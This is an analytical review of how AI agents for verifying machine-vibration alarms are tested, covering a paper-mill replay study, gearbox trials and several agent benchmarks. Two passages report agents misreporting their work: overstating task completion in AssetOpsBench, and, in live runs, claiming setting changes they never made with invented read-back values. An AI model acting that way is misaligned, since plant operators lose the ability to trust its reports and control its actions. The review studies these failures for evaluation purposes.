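The paper prints the first ten cases from the database in full. In the eighth, data from several channels on one component matched notes about outer-race faults at low levels. The matches stayed the same from batch to batch and no other fault appeared, so the agent stopped and predicted that the analyst's note would describe an outer-race fault. Eight days later, the analyst wrote that the fault's trend seemed to have levelled off and that they could wait a while. The evaluation agent marked the diagnosis correct.

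The agent was correct eight days before the analyst's note, but it was probably not ahead of the analyst, who had presumably been following the trend before writing that it had levelled off. The right response was to wait, and an agent that had gone on to order a new bearing would have ordered it too early.

| Case | What the analyst's note records | What the agent suspected | Evaluation agent's verdict |
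|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probable sensor problem | Sensor problem, perhaps an early bearing fault | Correct |
| 2 | New gearbox after an oil leak | Shaft or bearing problem, perhaps sensors | Partly correct |
| 3 | New calender rolls | Minor sensor problem | Wrong |
| 4 | New calender rolls | Sensor or cable problem | Wrong |
| 5 | Work order for a new cable | Cable problem | Correct |
| 6 | Sensor needs replacing | Sensor problem | Correct |
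| 7 | New sensor | Outer-race fault, perhaps a sensor problem | Correct |
| 8 | Outer-race fault, no longer growing | Outer-race fault | Correct |
| 9 | Work order for a new bearing | Sensor problem, perhaps a bearing fault | Partly correct |
| 10 | Inner-race fault, clearly visible | Inner-race fault, perhaps sensors or cables | Partly correct |

The agent mentioned a possible sensor or cable problem in nine of the ten cases. These are the most common faults on the machine, so that guess is likely to be right. A program that always answered "sensor or cable fault" would have been fully correct in four of these cases, compared with five for MindRAG. Ten cases are far too few to rank the two, but the paper should have made this comparison for the full experiment.

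Case 9 is the worrying one because the agent stopped on its own and reported what it judged to be mainly a sensor problem, four days before an analyst ordered a new bearing. If the plant had let the agent dismiss sensor alarms without review, the fault could have been missed. The study counts the case as partly correct.

### 71%, 65% or 55%

In the whole experiment, the evaluation agent marked 72 of 130 diagnoses fully correct, 20 partly correct and 38 wrong. Löwenmark and colleagues give an accuracy of 71% (92/130), which counts the partly correct diagnoses as correct, and a second figure of 65% (72/110), which excludes them. If they count as wrong, accuracy is 55% (72/130).

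The paper also reports 77 voluntary exits, where the agent raised an alarm, and 63 forced ones, which add up to 140 rather than 130. Changing 63 to 53 would correct the total, and the paper's figure of 59% for voluntary exits matches 77 out of 130. But the reported 67% accuracy of the forced diagnoses fits 42 out of 63 and doesn't fit any whole number out of 53, so this may be more than a typing error. The researchers suggest that the agent is more accurate when it chooses to raise an alarm, because 75% of those diagnoses were correct. Even with the printed numbers, the difference from 67% is only about one standard error.

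The study compares its agent with a simple program that searches the notes of the ten most similar recordings for keywords and chooses one of five classes by vote. The program was right 36% of the time. The agent did much better with the same search method, which suggests that reading whole notes and time gaps helps. Some of the improvement probably comes from how the answers were marked. "Replaced" was one of the five classes, so the program could lose a point by answering "bearing fault" when the note recorded a new bearing. The evaluation agent's instructions treat that answer as correct, and the agent being tested could also earn partial credit by naming several suspects.

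The keyword program's accuracy rose from 36% to 82% when the researchers left the component's own recordings in the database, so notes about the fault under test can greatly raise accuracy in a replay. In a related test, a vote among similar recordings identified which of twelve component types was involved 81% of the time, even without recordings from the same channel. The search is evidently much better at recognising a kind of machine than a kind of fault. Löwenmark and colleagues similarly caution that machine-learning models trained on such data may learn a machine's background noise instead of its faults.

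### Twenty periods after a repair

To test for false alarms, the researchers gave the agent only data from after an annotation about a replacement, ending 16 to 18 days after the note. The agent stopped early in two of 20 such periods. In one, which they call the only true false alarm, it suspected sensor faults on two channels and imbalance on a third, after a crew had replaced the roller. In the other, they report that it correctly found no alarm was needed, but they could not tell why it had stopped. Four of the 20 diagnoses were wrong, including the false alarm. In all four, the agent suspected a sensor or cable, but the note recorded a new roller.

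The printed cases don't quite match this account. Two of the ten end eight days after the repair, so they are probably the two early exits. One is the false alarm, and in the other the agent diagnosed a bearing problem on a roller the crew had just replaced because of bearing damage. If that was the second early exit, two false alarms in 20 would be a fairer count.

One false alarm in 20 is a rate of 5%, which Löwenmark and colleagues call significantly better than existing systems. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. With two false alarms, it would run from 1% to 32%.

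The rate over time is more useful to a plant. Twenty periods of about 17 days make 340 days, or 0.93 machine-years if each component counts as a machine, so one false alarm in that time is roughly one per machine-year. At that rate, the 126 components in this study would produce about 135 false alarms a year, or one every two to three days, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 750 a year. Even 135 might be a big improvement for analysts who each handle some 5,000 alarms a year, but the group does not report how many components those 5,000 come from. The machines were also freshly repaired, so the true rate on ageing ones could be higher.

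The researchers also compare the 75% accuracy of the agent's alarms with the fewer than 20% of existing alarms that analysts find informative, but warn that a direct comparison is difficult. Every period in the first experiment ended with an annotation. Suppose that one 50-day period in ten does so in ordinary service. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 would then end with an annotation, and in those the agent would raise about 45 correct alarms and 15 wrong ones. In the other 900, a false-alarm rate of 5% per 17 days comes to 14% per period, or 126 false alarms. Only 45 of the 186 alarms, or 24%, would be correct. Using the low or high end of the false-alarm rate's 95% interval changes that figure to 71% or 8%. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large improvement and with no improvement.

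For alarm verification, the forced diagnoses are probably more relevant than the alarms, because a verifier has to give a verdict on every alarm it receives. Löwenmark and colleagues similarly argue that accurate forced diagnoses are valuable alongside existing, highly sensitive alarm systems. But nine of the ten printed cases from this experiment follow an actual or probable replacement, and in seven of them the agent's main suspicion was a fault. Some of these answers may describe the past repair, since the agent was also instructed to guess the note's content. This ambiguity is a reason not to test a verifier this way.

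### Analysts' notes as the right answers

Nobody opened a machine for this study, so the analysts' annotations serve as ground truth. The group has spent years making them usable. *Processing of Condition Monitoring Annotations with BERT and Technical Language Substitution*, by Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues, describes the method MindRAG uses for text search, and the group's *Labelling of Annotated Condition Monitoring Data Through Technical Language Processing* proposes turning such notes into training labels. But better language processing can't add information that the analyst didn't have or didn't write down.

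Some notes are guesses, so an agent that agrees with one has only matched an opinion. In two of the printed cases, the analyst wrote only that a cable had "probably" been changed. In another, the level had jumped after the crew fitted a new sensor, but the machine sounded fine on site, and the analyst wondered whether something was wrong with the sensor.

Other notes describe work that vibration could never have predicted. Crews change calender rolls, which smooth the finished paper, on a regular schedule, and a gearbox with an oil leak may vibrate normally. The researchers kept these cases to avoid biasing the experiment in the agent's favor, but this mixes the agent's mistakes with questions that had no answer in the data. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025), which replays data from real heating substations, handles this more cleanly. It sorts 73 faults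 by how well monitoring could be expected to reveal them, rating 50 as high potential, 16 as low, and seven as unclear. It then selects the relevant faults before testing its detection method.

Each note also describes a whole component, while a fault may be visible in only one of its channels. If a component has four channels and one shows the damage, a program that judged every channel perfectly would agree with the note only 25% of the time. Löwenmark and colleagues therefore had the agent weigh all channels together and give one diagnosis per component.

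Work orders can also be unreliable records of faults. The software in *Plant Memory* (2026) raises a warning when a technician's text describes a breakdown but the order classes the job as preventive. Counting faults by work type would miss that breakdown. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) describes a language model that extracts failure types from maintenance logs. One type, an overload alarm with no confirmed hardware defect, is useful for studying false alarms. But the entry for failing batteries lists preventive replacement of a full set of batteries as a possible symptom, which treats a maintenance decision as evidence of a fault. MindRAG's evaluation agent made a similar mistake when it marked "bearing problem" correct on a roller with a brand-new bearing.

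### A language model as the judge

The evaluation agent saved the researchers from reading 150 long diagnoses in Swedish. Some of its instructions are sensible, such as treating cable and sensor faults as the same thing, since the two are almost impossible to tell apart in the signals. But the agent did not follow its instructions consistently. A diagnosis that puts a bearing fault first when the note concerns a sensor should be classed as partly correct, yet the agent marked case 7, which fits that description, as correct. In both case 1 and case 10, the diagnosis listed the right fault first and added other possibilities, but the agent marked case 1 correct and case 10 only partly correct.

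An experienced analyst helped check the first ten cases in the monitoring system's database and disagreed with the evaluation agent on two, both concerning the calender rolls. The analyst knew that the change was routine, found a few signs of a corrupted signal beforehand, and accepted the tested agent's answer that there might be a minor sensor problem. The human check therefore raised the tested agent's score, as Löwenmark and colleagues fairly point out. Still, two disagreements in ten are compatible with a disagreement rate from 3% to 56%, which is too wide a range for correcting the 71%. The ten cases were also not a random sample.

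Human judges are practical on a larger scale. For *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), three people with backgrounds in vibration analysis and maintenance rated 100 randomly chosen pairs of diagnosis reports in a blind test. They gave the specially trained model 4.50 out of 5 for technical accuracy and the one without that training 3.54. But human judges have biases too. These raters preferred the trained model partly because the other kept recommending further checks when the evidence was already strong. Their preference may be sound, but plant operators who want to know when an agent needs a second opinion should be careful about rewarding confidence.

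A language model can also judge better if it has less to interpret. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tests an agent on nine tasks from a plant's records, four of them diagnoses of real incidents such as a chain of shutdowns at low airflow. For each task, the researchers listed in advance the points a right answer should contain and the plausible mistakes that the data could lead to. The judge received these lists and the answer, but was not told which model had written it or what background knowledge that model had. In MindRAG's case 9, "sensor fault" would have been an obvious entry on the list of mistakes. With only nine tasks, though, the scores would provide little evidence about rare errors.

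Löwenmark and colleagues concede most of this. They write that evaluating the agent's output objectively is difficult and that they have not done so. They propose structured reviews by outside experts and comparisons with existing monitoring systems. They add that nobody can reproduce the results exactly, because a language model may answer differently each time. Repeating the runs would at least have shown how often a verdict changes.

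### Recordings that nobody wrote about

All 150 runs started from an annotation rather than an alarm, so the study gives no figure for retention, which is what a plant most needs to know before it lets an agent dismiss alarms. To measure retention, researchers would have to extract the old alarms, including the thousands that analysts looked at and closed without a note.

Leaving out unannotated data also affects how MindRAG works. The search always returns five recordings, all with notes attached, usually about a fault or a repair. A healthy machine can match a recording from after a repair, but the database contains no ordinary recordings from machines that nobody had reason to write about. This may be one reason the agent suspected sensors so often. The instructions probably contributed, because they described the data as coming from around the date of a note.

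The researchers left these recordings out because a missing note doesn't prove that a machine was healthy. The district-heating dataset partly solves this problem because it contains 65 predefined normal events alongside its 73 faults. If a method raised no false alarms on those 65 events, its false-alarm rate would be below 4.5% with 95% confidence, assuming the events are independent.

Detecting bad sensor signals, in particular, may not require a language model. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Measurement Data Quality Assessment and Erroneous Signal Identification* (2026) tests a statistical method for finding them in wind-turbine data, including 4,646 recordings made on one main bearing over two and a half years. It measures false detections as the share of flagged recordings that were valid. That is close to the right measure for a plant that wants to dismiss alarms caused by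 bad signals, because wrongly flagging a valid recording could lead the plant to dismiss a real fault. A method like this would also be a stronger baseline for MindRAG than keyword voting.

### Notes from the future

MindRAG's database covers the same years as the test, so when the agent examines a recording from March, it may retrieve a note from June. An agent in service couldn't do this. Löwenmark and colleagues argue that similarity between signals doesn't depend on the date as long as the machine runs under much the same conditions, as theirs did. They therefore consider a database from a year later as good as one from a year earlier, provided the agent receives the new recordings in order. They also ended the first experiment at the annotation date, because a sudden change in the matches after that would have revealed a repair.

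The argument works for unrelated faults, because a pitted outer race in one drying cylinder is a good example of that fault whenever it happened. It fails when a later note concerns the same event. Analysts recorded the calender-roll change of 12 November 2020 on more than one component, in identical words. In one run after that repair, the agent retrieved notes about new calender rolls, and the evaluation agent gave it partial credit for mentioning them. The component's own notes were excluded, so these must have come from another component and were quite possibly about the same job. An agent examining the rolls a week before the change could have retrieved the same notes.

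Information about bearing faults may leak in the same way. The paper's machine hierarchy has a group for the free-side ends of seven drying cylinders, which suggests that the two ends of a cylinder can be separate components. Vibration travels through the cylinder, and analysts sometimes see a drive-side fault through the free-side sensor. Excluding the notes on one end would then leave the agent with notes on the other end that may describe the same fault. We don't know how much this helped the agent, but the keyword program's fall from 82% to 36% shows how much notes on the same component can help.

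The MindRAG group could fix this fairly simply by filling the database with notes from 2020, testing on 2021, and treating both ends of a roller, or all components in one repair job, as a single unit. The tools for reading plant data and control actions in *Narrow and Deep* have a similar cutoff and return nothing from after the moment of the task. The MindRAG agent would have fewer old cases to draw on, as it would in a new installation.

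The group does not appear to have published a replay of that kind since, although Löwenmark completed a thesis on the subject, *Technical Language Supervision and Agentic AI for Condition Monitoring* (2025). Stronger language models may well interpret the retrieved notes better than the 2025 agent did, but they would still receive the same notes. Löwenmark told SKF Evolution that every installation is different and that users would need to train the models on their own data, so any plant using such an agent would have to run its own replay.

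## Controlled tests with known faults

In a controlled test, unlike in the MindRAG replay, researchers know what is wrong with the machine because they damaged it themselves or took it apart afterwards. This gives much better ground truth, but usually for only a few machines running under conditions that suit the researchers.

### Sixteen diagnoses of one gearbox

*Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Round Robin Study* (Sheng, 2012) describes one of the best tests of this kind. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) had put a test gearbox into a wind turbine, where two accidental losses of oil damaged its bearings and gears. Engineers brought the gearbox back to the laboratory, ran it on a test stand with a motor in place of the wind, and recorded its vibration with 12 accelerometers before a workshop took it apart.

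NREL gave the recordings to 16 partners, seven universities and nine from the private sector, without telling them where the damage was or how severe it was. The partners received the tooth counts and bearing types, from which they could calculate the defect frequencies, and had two months to diagnose the damage by any method they liked. The 30 recordings lasted one minute each: ten at 1,200 rpm and 25% of rated power, ten at 1,800 rpm and 25%, and ten at 1,800 rpm and 50%.

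The workshop found 12 damaged items. After learning this, the partners agreed that vibration analysis should be able to detect seven of them, including scuffed gears and overheated bearings on the high-speed shaft. NREL scored the diagnoses against those seven. The best partner found five, and most partners had more missed faults than false alarms.

Five out of seven is a generous score, because the people under test helped choose which faults counted after seeing the answers. The turbine's owner would have had to deal with all 12. But some of the seven were probably unfair tests. *A Two-Stage Diagnosis Framework for Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring* (Tamilselvan, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports that the damage listed for one set of bearings was actually on a spacer, and that the damage to another bearing was only on surfaces where no roller runs. Such damage doesn't produce the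 regular knocks that analysts look for. So even after dismantling a machine, researchers have to decide which faults the data could have revealed, and they should do this before they see anyone's diagnosis.

Tamilselvan and colleagues also report that their own blind analysis found five of the seven faults, with the right severity, and raised no false alarms. Their method closely resembles one in Sheng's report, so this is probably one of the sixteen original results and not a second success. It relies on sidebands, the smaller peaks that appear on either side of a gear's or bearing's main frequency when the part is damaged. A program checks whether the sidebands on the two sides differ in shape or height, and whether they are higher than the main peak. Because the frequencies of different parts overlap, the program can attribute a fault to the wrong part, so the method includes a second,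 graphical check of each suspicious spectrum. This check is much like an analyst's review, so we can infer little from the absence of false alarms about how the program would have performed alone.

The best score, five out of seven faults, has an exact 95% confidence interval of 29% to 96%. Even this interval treats the faults as independent, although they were all in one gearbox and mostly had the same causes. With 16 partners, the best score also includes some luck. If 16 people had tossed a coin for each of the seven faults, there would be a 98% chance that at least one got five or more right. But coin-tossers would also have condemned about half of the healthy parts, so the lack of false alarms is more impressive than the number of faults found.

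Testing one gearbox on a test stand can't show other things a plant needs to know. NREL limited the load to 50% of rated power to avoid destroying the gearbox, and faults may look different at full load. Half an hour of recordings is too short to show a trend, whereas plant analysts mostly judge how a signal has changed over months. The partners came to want recordings from the gearbox in good condition, and NREL later shared some spectra. They also had good reason to expect damage, while a verifier mostly receives alarms from machines that need no repair. Nobody had to decide whether to stop the gearbox or judge how long it could have kept running.

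NREL later published vibration data from this gearbox and from a healthy one of the same design. Sheng (2014), in *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Vibration Analysis Benchmarking Datasets*, explains that there had been very few efforts to validate commercial monitoring systems for wind turbines, perhaps because test data were scarce. A plant could test an agent on these recordings today. But the list of damage has been public since 2012, and a language model may well have been trained on it, so a convincing blind test would need a machine taken apart only recently.

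### Agents that answer questions about machines

Tests of language-model agents include many more cases, but most ask questions about stored data, and nobody dismantles any equipment. For *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 tasks about equipment in a real data centre, mainly four chillers and two air handlers. One task asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The chiller had been off for days and its power reading was zero, so the right answer is that the data don't support a forecast. An alarm verifier must also recognise when the data can't support a verdict.

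GPT-4.1 scored highest on the benchmark's published leaderboard, completing 65% of the tasks. It completed only 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance instead of deciding the next step after each one. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher, so the differences between set-ups are more informative than the top score.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, moved the plant's records into their own graph database, which stores the links between machines, sensors and faults. They had GPT-4 write database queries instead of reading through documents, and the score rose from 65% to 82–83%. They also reached 99% with hand-written rules and no language model, but they had written the rules for this benchmark, and 53 of the 139 answers came from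 the rules without a graph search. An agent's score therefore describes the whole installation, and it may no longer apply if a plant changes its database after the test.

Patel and colleagues also looked for recurring mistakes in 881 records of agents at work and found 122 cases in which an agent had overstated how much of the task it had completed. An agent verifying an alarm could similarly report dismissing it "after checking all channels" when it had opened only one.

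*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to fault diagnosis. It uses public data on bearings, motors, gearboxes, aircraft engines and batteries for 99 tasks, such as classifying a fault or estimating how long a part will last. The agents have 39 specialised tools that run established diagnostic methods. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%. Without the specialised tools, Opus solved 25%. In most failures, the agent made the correct tool calls in the wrong order.

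The agent did less well at diagnosing the faults. Opus classified motor faults with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for a published baseline, and bearing faults with 87.2%, compared with 91.3%. In nearly a third of motor cases, it had trouble judging the fault's severity, which often determines whether the crew has to act.

Li and colleagues mention that studies of industrial adoption typically put the accuracy an agent needs to work unsupervised at about 85%. That is much too low for dismissing alarms, because the example plant with expensive stops needed an agent that retains 99.7% of real alarms. The benchmark is also partly circular. For many tasks, the right answers come from the same algorithms the agents use as tools, and the experts revised or dropped any task the tools couldn't solve. The results therefore can't show whether an agent can detect that its tools are inadequate.

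### A fixed program that checks the evidence

In *Agentic4PDM*, released in October 2026, the agents work directly on the signals. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) cut recordings from bearings and motors into windows of 2,048 measurements, and the agents must decide which of several known conditions each window shows. A program first retrieves the most similar labelled example of each possible condition. Two agents then compare the new signal with these examples, one looking at the steady stretches and the other at the unusual ones, and list the conditions that seem plausible.

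A third agent then investigates. It must name the signal properties that are still unclear and commit to a set of measuring tools before it sees any results, so it can't keep trying tools until one supports a particular diagnosis. A fixed program, called the host, runs the same tools on labelled examples. If a tool gets any example wrong, its result counts only as advice. The host accepts the final diagnosis only if the diagnosed condition was on the original list and the agent has completed at least one round of measurements. Otherwise, it marks the diagnosis as not admitted.

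These checks helped on one public bearing dataset with three conditions, where the system was right 47% of the time, compared with 36% without the rules for requesting and weighing measurements. But 47% is poor, since guessing among three equally common conditions gives 33%. The system did better on 330 recordings from a customer, where its macro-F1 was 74%, more than 12 points above the best alternative. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each condition and averages the results.) But those recordings come from a noise and vibration tester on a production line, so they show how bearings sound at quality inspection, not after years in a machine.

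Nguyen and colleagues also tested the system on 100 hard windows from each public dataset, chosen because many conventional methods had already got them wrong. This selection accounts for part of the system's lead over those methods.

The paper's most useful result for alarm verification is how often the system changed a conventional classifier's answer. On two of the datasets, it corrected a wrong answer in 19.9% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10.2%. When two conventional classifiers agreed, the figures were 17.2% and 9.2%. That is a clear gain in accuracy, but a plant would want to know which errors the system introduced. An analyst still hears about the bearing if the system mistakes an inner-race fault for an outer-race fault, but the plant may miss the fault if the system changes "damaged" to "healthy".

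Each diagnosis cost about ten US cents, so an agent could examine 5,000 alarms for around $500. At that price, a plant can afford to run each stored alarm through the agent many times under different conditions.

### Right diagnosis, wrong action

A plant can still come to harm when the diagnosis is right. Suppose an agent correctly concludes that a chemical reactor has lost cooling, but recommends a change that relies on a faulty flow meter or that it has no authority to make. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, describe a test for this, released in August 2026. The agent has to submit a structured record with its proposed action, diagnosis, evidence and authority, and a fixed program puts the record through five "hard gates". ADMITBench isn't designed for alarm verification, but its gates translate fairly easily:

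| Gate | What ADMITBench checks | What this could mean for a dismissed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the description of the plant | The bearing named in the record exists |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and current | The agent used this week's spectra |
| T2 | The agent understands the hazard well enough to justify the action | It knows that a broken sensor can hide bearing damage |
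| T3 | Procedures and the agent's authority permit the action | The plant lets it dismiss cable alarms on this machine |
| T4 | The action has no unacceptable physical consequences | If the dismissal is wrong, the machine can still run safely until the next check |

In ADMITBench, an action must pass every gate to receive a score. Evidence and understanding of the hazard each count for 15% of that score, admissibility and usefulness for 20% each, and physical consequences for 30%. An action with full marks for everything except physical consequences gets no score, although the weights alone would give it 0.70.

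An agent that can't identify a fault may still pass by escalating to someone who can, because "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority. "Hold" would be the right answer for the paper mill bearing that didn't need replacing for a year. A plant would have to limit such answers, or an agent could pass by escalating every alarm.

ADMITBench includes two simulated plants, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column. The same project wrote both, and the white paper contains no results for any model. Misra and colleagues state that passing the test doesn't show that an agent is ready for deployment. They also warn that a verdict is only as reliable as the plant description it is based on. The physical check would be especially hard for bearings, since it would require predicting how damage grows over several months, which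 is a large part of the analyst's job.

### Changing one thing at a time

An agent may do well on a fixed set of cases and fail when something about them changes. Plants can test this quite cheaply, because they can make most of the changes to alarms they have already stored:

| What changes | How to test it | What a good verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or load | Use recordings of the same fault at other speeds and loads | Still passes the alarm on |
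| A sensor fails, or someone swaps two | Replace a channel with a flat line, or exchange two channels | Reports the problem and doesn't call the machine healthy |
| Data are missing | Delete one channel or the last two weeks | Asks for the data or passes the alarm on |
| The machine type is new | Remove all cases of one type from the agent's database, then test on that type | Passes on more alarms than usual |
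| Old annotations are wrong | Change "bearing" to "cable" in some of the notes | Notices that the note and the signal disagree |
| The request has different wording | Rephrase it or rename the component | Gives the same verdict |
| Nothing | Run every alarm several times | Gives the same verdict each time |
| The language model is new | Run the old and new versions on the same alarms | Dismisses no real alarm that the old version passed on |

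In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures. The model answered 88.0% of 534 test questions correctly. They then reworded the questions, shuffled and relabelled the options, and added plausible wrong answers. The model's score fell to 43.1% and 40.8% on two altered versions of the test.

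This result probably exaggerates the effect of wording. The same model without training fell from 55.4% to about 15%, whereas random guessing on the original questions would score about 28%. New wording alone should not push a model below guessing, so the altered questions must also have been harder, perhaps because some had several correct answers. The 88% may be inflated too. A simple search for similar training questions, with no language model, got 73.4% right, which suggests that many test questions closely resembled ones in the training set.

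For agents with tools, the results in PHMForge are a better guide. On 24 battery tasks, Opus succeeded in 91.7% of runs when the request was worded formally and 80.6% when it was worded as an operator might put it. This 11-point drop is much smaller than Damarla and Zhu's, but still far too large for an agent that dismisses alarms. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes simple tests for sensitivity to wording, using changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06" or adding irrelevant details to a request.

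Agents have more trouble with a new type of machine. Li and colleagues report that agents completed 84.1% of tasks on familiar equipment but only 42.7% when they had to switch from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors without preparation. On an extra set of 15 AssetOpsBench tasks about the compressor on a metro train, agents completed four, or 26.7%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 55%, but even 55% is low. A plant that has tested an agent only on drying cylinders should therefore assume that it has no evidence of how the agent will perform on pumps.

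An agent's overall score can stay the same across repeated runs while its individual verdicts change. An agent that wrongly dismisses five of 100 real alarms in each of three runs may miss the same five every time, or as many as 15 different ones in total. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their system three times, its overall scores had a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points, but that doesn't show whether its individual verdicts were consistent. PHMForge therefore also counts the tasks that an agent solves in all three runs. Opus solved all five tasks about remaining battery life in every run when it had its tools, but just one when it could only search through text about the same data.

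Changing the language model can make a large difference or almost none. In PHMForge, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 points apart. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, by contrast, got nearly identical results with three versions of GPT-4, because the results depended mostly on the database. A higher score wouldn't be enough for a plant to approve an update, because the new model might be right more often overall and still dismiss serious alarms that the old one passed on. Each time it updates the model, the plant needs to count the changed verdicts in both directions, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

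We know less about failed sensors, but *Narrow and Deep* includes one case, in which a humidity reading stuck at zero triggered a chain of shutdowns at low airflow. When the agents' instructions included the lesson operators had learned from the incident, the agents always identified the stuck reading as the trigger. Without the lesson, they earned only a third of the points for identifying it. The original journal entry was still available, but the agents used the search tool in only 4 of 24 attempts across this incident and one other. A plant that knows which of its sensors are unreliable should put that in the instructions rather than expect the agent to look it up.

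The other changes have had less attention. AssetOpsBench's chiller task is a good model for testing missing data, but one task can't give a failure rate. Researchers could test changes in speed and load now, because NREL's recordings already contain the same damage at two speeds and two loads. Wrong annotations could be particularly harmful to Agentic4PDM because it uses labelled examples both to compare signals and to check its tools. The choice of examples affects its accuracy, which fell from 47% to 37% when the researchers retrieved the most similar examples overall instead of one for each condition.

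### From the test rig to the plant

Accuracy on a test rig often fails to carry over even to another laboratory dataset. Nguyen and colleagues tested each of their measuring tools alone, without the agents. The best one on the first bearing dataset scored a macro-F1 of 37.9% there but only 22.9% on a motor dataset and 16.7% on a second bearing dataset. With three equally common conditions, a program that always gave the same answer would also score 16.7%, so the tool was of no use on the second bearing dataset.

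Researchers often damage bearings deliberately, for instance by cutting a groove, and a clean groove may not sound like damage that has grown over a year. Sheng considered the NREL gearbox unusual partly because its faults had not been introduced deliberately. Test rigs also tend to run at steady speeds, whereas a wind turbine's speed keeps changing, which smears a sharp peak over many frequencies. One team in the NREL study had to convert its recordings from equal steps of time to equal steps of shaft rotation before it could analyse them.

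Data leakage, also possible in the MindRAG replay, can inflate scores on a test rig. If researchers cut one long recording into windows and use some for training and others for testing, a program can score well by recognising that particular bearing rather than the fault. Many datasets contain too few bearings to use different ones for training and testing.

Perhaps the most important difference for alarm verification is the mix of cases. The task in a bearing dataset is usually to detect damage or identify the damaged part. In the paper mill, the analyst more often has to tell a damaged bearing from a loose cable, a broken sensor or a routine change of rolls. A rig with good cables and working sensors provides no examples of these other causes, so even perfect accuracy on the rig wouldn't show that an agent can sort a plant's alarms.

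Public tests don't reliably show which agents will do best on new tasks. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues describe a contest based on AssetOpsBench, in which 149 teams took part and agents were ranked on both public and hidden tasks. For planning, the two rankings of 20 teams agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the tasks, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13. With so few teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, so a plant would have had little reason to trust the public ranking of how well agents carried out tasks.

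*Narrow and Deep* tested agents on stored records and then on a working plant. GLM-5.2, the largest model tested on stored records, avoided the most tempting mistake in 97.8% of trials when its instructions included a description of the plant. The researchers then let GLM-5.2 and one other model change settings on a real air-handling system that several research groups use every day. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the temperature or humidity to the requested level. A fixed safety program refused 25 of their 61 commands, mostly because the agent tried to change a setting that the run didn't allow. The researchers hadn't told the agents which setting was allowed, so some refusals were to be expected.

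The agents' reports were a bigger problem. Depending on the run, between 24% and 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the evidence it had at that point. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported changes to settings that they had never made. In one of these runs, the agent sent no command for over three hours but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave a value supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it found the setting unchanged and attributed this to the plant.

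These figures and the 97.8% measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other. But a test that scored only final diagnoses on stored data could easily have missed this behaviour. An agent that verifies alarms could likewise report that it had compared this week's spectrum with last month's when it had opened neither. A plant should therefore record every tool call separately and judge from that record what the agent checked.

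## Trials in service: helicopter vibration monitoring

A helicopter's engines drive the main rotor through a gearbox, and the people on board are unlikely to survive if that gearbox breaks up in flight. Since the early 1990s, North Sea helicopters have therefore carried health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which record gearbox vibration during flights. Software turns each recording into condition indicators, such as vibration strength at the frequency at which gear teeth meet, and raises an alert when an indicator crosses its threshold.

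In 2002, mechanics removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter after a warning from its chip detector, a magnet that catches metal particles in the oil. They found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of the gears that carry power to the rotor. HUMS had raised no alert. Such a crack normally sheds no metal, and the warning came only because a secondary crack happened to release a fragment.

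The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then commissioned GE Aviation to develop a better way of analysing HUMS data. GE worked on it with the operator Bristow Helicopters from 2004 to 2009. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the whole programme, including two periods of live use. GE wrote the underlying reports on its own system, but they include the system's failures.

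This system is much older than language-model agents and quite different from them. It always gives the same score to the same data, doesn't read maintenance notes and can't report a check that it didn't make. It analysed the condition indicators separately and raised its own alerts, rather than verifying those from HUMS, and it wasn't allowed to dismiss any alerts. HUMS remained the system that Bristow had to respond to.

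A paper mill's machines are also far more varied than Bristow's 15 helicopters, which were all AS332Ls. GE could compare any gearbox with more than a hundred others of the same design. But a mill can open its own bearings, whereas Bristow sent rejected gearboxes to the manufacturer and had to ask what was wrong with them. The trials are therefore more useful for showing how to run and judge a live test than for predicting an agent's error rates. The live runs in *Narrow and Deep* are more recent, but their agents controlled a plant and didn't verify alarms.

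### A model of a healthy fleet

Serious gearbox faults are rare, so GE had too few examples to train a program to recognise them. It modelled normal behaviour instead and looked for recordings that didn't fit. For each of 35 monitored parts, it described the fleet's past data with a Gaussian mixture model:

*p*(**x**) = *w*₁*N*(**x**; **μ**₁, **Σ**₁) + … + *w*ₖ*N*(**x**; **μ**ₖ, **Σ**ₖ)

Here **x** is the list of condition indicators from one recording. Each *N* is a bell-shaped cluster with centre **μ** and spread **Σ**, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A single bell curve would fit badly because healthy gearboxes differ in how much they vibrate. The model outputs a fitness score, which falls as a recording becomes less likely under the model.

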